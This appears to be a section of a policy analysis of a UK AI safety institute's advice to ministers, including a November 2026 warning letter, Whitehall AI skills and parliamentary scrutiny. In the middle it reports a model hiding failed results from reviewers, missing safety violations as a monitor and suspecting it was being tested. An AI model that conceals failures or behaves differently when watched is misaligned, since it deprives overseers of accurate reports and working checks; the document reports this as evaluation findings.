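It is debatable how much the institute's advice changed what ministers did. Their letter imposed no new duties, and in it they acknowledged that the steps they recommended were the same ones firms should take against ordinary hackers. Anthropic had already warned that the model was dangerous, and the National Cyber Security Centre had its own experts, so ministers could probably have sent a similar letter without the institute.

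Without the institute's tests, however, ministers would have been relying largely on a company's description of its own product. According to Stephenson Harwood, people disagreed about how much Mythos mattered, and governments wanted independent verification. The institute provided it within a week, which DSIT could not have done in June 2023, when it had only one frontier researcher. This seems a real gain in knowledge, although the decision it led to was modest. It is also a single, unusually visible case, and advice that ministers ignored would be much harder to find.

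### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's warning to Andy Burnham about human control of AI led to a bigger response. De Zoete and Burnikell dated their four-page letter 29 November. Burnham received it that day and the next afternoon read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other House of Commons committees. Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, published a transcript of the exchange.

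The directors used the institute's own tests and figures from the companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that the institute had found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hiding failed results from reviewers. Institute staff also had the model review transcripts that contained known safety violations. It missed violations in 19 per cent of them, and in 51 per cent when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This matters because companies increasingly use one AI system to check another.

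In 85 per cent of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so good results from those runs would not be very reassuring.

The evidence that AI was speeding up AI research came from the companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Ministers had wanted to stop relying on such reports, but the institute cannot measure what happens inside the companies' research teams. At the hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

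The passages that Burnham and the press quoted describe a risk and do not recommend a policy. The policy came from Burnham. He set out four principles:

- People must stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
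- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The institute had until a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December to publish details of international standards he had promised. The Prime Minister's Office also mentioned £500 million for testing AI and strengthening cyber defences, but that money came from the October Budget.

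Burnham could hardly have devised all this in a day. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, before the letter arrived. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister says his intervention came from conversations with the companies and other leaders as well as the institute. The letter was therefore probably a public statement of advice he had already heard and largely accepted. He had asked the institute to publish it, which suggests he wanted the institute's authority behind a decision he had already made.

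This is still good evidence that technical advice reached the top of government. Burnham read out the directors' statement that they were "highly uncertain", a caveat that a politician trying to impress could easily have dropped. He called the institute "a global asset" and credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it.

Burnham was less careful about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. In the letter he quoted, the directors had written that it was highly uncertain how far this would go. Burnham added that the prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". He may well be right, but within hours The Straits Times had attributed his words to the institute, which had made a weaker claim.

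### Skills outside the institute

Most departments will never test a frontier model, but they do have to decide whether to buy or build AI systems, and whether a supplier's claims are true. The institute's knowledge helps only partly with these decisions, because a researcher who can get past a chatbot's safeguards may not know whether it would save time in a benefits office.

The Incubator for AI is closer to that problem, because it builds AI tools for public services. According to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, the government moved it from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in 2024, along with the Government Digital Service, which runs the state's main digital services. The Incubator later became part of the Government Digital Service. In July 2026 the whole service moved to the culture department, while the institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved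 to the Cabinet Office.

The people who test AI and the people who build with it shared a department for about two years and then separated. Dunlop called DSIT's break-up a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. She argued that DSIT could consider AI together with digital services and other technologies. The AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments, neither of which contains the Incubator.

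The new arrangement has some merit. By Dunlop's own account, DSIT struggled at first to influence other departments and had trouble recruiting for senior posts when it took over digital government. The Cabinet Office is closer to the Prime Minister and may find it easier to get other ministries to act. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, brings scientific authority as chair of the 2026 AI Taskforce, which leads on AI adoption across the public sector. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, he reports directly to the Prime Minister. Leung also advises the taskforce on security, which links it to the institute.

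Dunlop replies that the Government Digital Service was once in the Cabinet Office and found it hard to change other departments from there too. She seems right that a central position isn't enough, but the new arrangement was only four months old at the end of November.

The government had also been slow to put anyone in overall charge of AI skills. It appointed its first chief AI officer, Kalbir Sohi, around the start of 2026, more than two years after the institute began. Global Government Forum's *UK government appoints first chief AI officer* (2026) describes the post as the most senior AI job in the public sector. Sohi was to oversee the Government Digital Service's AI teams and lead the testing and expansion of AI projects across departments. He had held the post for about six months when ministers moved the service.

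Parliament has treated the use of AI in departments as a separate subject from the institute's work. In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, held a hearing on a National Audit Office report about AI in government. The House of Commons' *Use of AI in Government* (2025) lists as witnesses the most senior official at DSIT, the chief operating officer of the civil service and the government's chief technology officer, none of them from the institute. Nobody had given the institute the job of training other ministries, so it would be unfair to blame it for their weak AI skills, but its growth is also not evidence that those skills have improved.

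A cyberattack in November 2026 raised doubts about how far the institute's warnings had spread. It forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Seven months earlier, ministers had told businesses to prepare for AI-assisted hacking. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the hackers had used AI, and he ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. The government also promised to consider bringing its own services under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens the rules for essential services such as energy and water.

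Well-prepared organisations get hacked too, so one successful attack does not prove that officials had ignored the institute. Old computer systems may have contributed more than a lack of knowledge. The government had known about the danger since at least April, but the attack still disrupted the department's services.

The institute's hiring method has spread, as the Civil Service Commission now gives class approvals to other bodies. It is less clear that the institute's expertise has spread. The approvals may eventually help departments recruit their own specialists, if they can afford them.

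### Whether one unit is enough

The state has concentrated its expertise in one well-paid unit. Critics can reasonably object to this, but a central team that other departments can consult makes better use of scarce researchers. Britain has about two dozen ministerial departments, so 100 researchers spread evenly among them would be about four to each. Four people could not run the Mythos tests or keep up with every new model, and they would not have the colleagues who are one of the institute's main attractions.

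A central team still depends on somebody in each department knowing when to consult it and how to use the answer. A few technically minded officials in each large ministry would probably add more to the government's knowledge than another 20 researchers at the institute.

The institute also loses expertise when staff leave. Short contracts make departures likely among researchers, and the institute has lost people who connect research with policy too. According to Fernández Ashman, Brigit Goebelbecker, who left to run a charity, had worked across its policy, technical and operational teams. Someone with that experience is hard to replace because she knows which researcher to ask and what a minister will need to know.

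The institute keeps its tests, software and past results when a researcher leaves, and these made a quick judgement on Mythos possible. A new recruit can run an existing test on a new model within days. Designing new tests is harder and depends on experienced people. The institute needed new ones, having said in April that tests on networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. Access to unreleased models, which Washington had interrupted that autumn, also depends on experienced people.

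Byrne's committee of MPs has struggled to meet the institute's staff. It asked for a meeting in July 2026 as part of an inquiry into AI, business and the future of work. On 7 September, Byrne complained in a letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then proposed a date during Parliament's recess for the party conferences. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote. He asked for a response by 15 September.

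The institute does not appear to have answered in public. The government announced the end of the institute's parent department in July and the institute's director changed in August, but arranging a meeting doesn't take two months, even in a reorganisation. In 2023 Ian Hogarth gave evidence to a House of Lords committee less than three months after the government announced his appointment.

The delay matters because much of the institute's advice is private. A committee that cannot question the institute's staff is unlikely to find out whether ministers have understood that advice or left out the inconvenient parts. Parliament heard the November warning within a day because Burnham chose to read the letter aloud. A prime minister who disliked the institute's conclusions could have kept the letter private.
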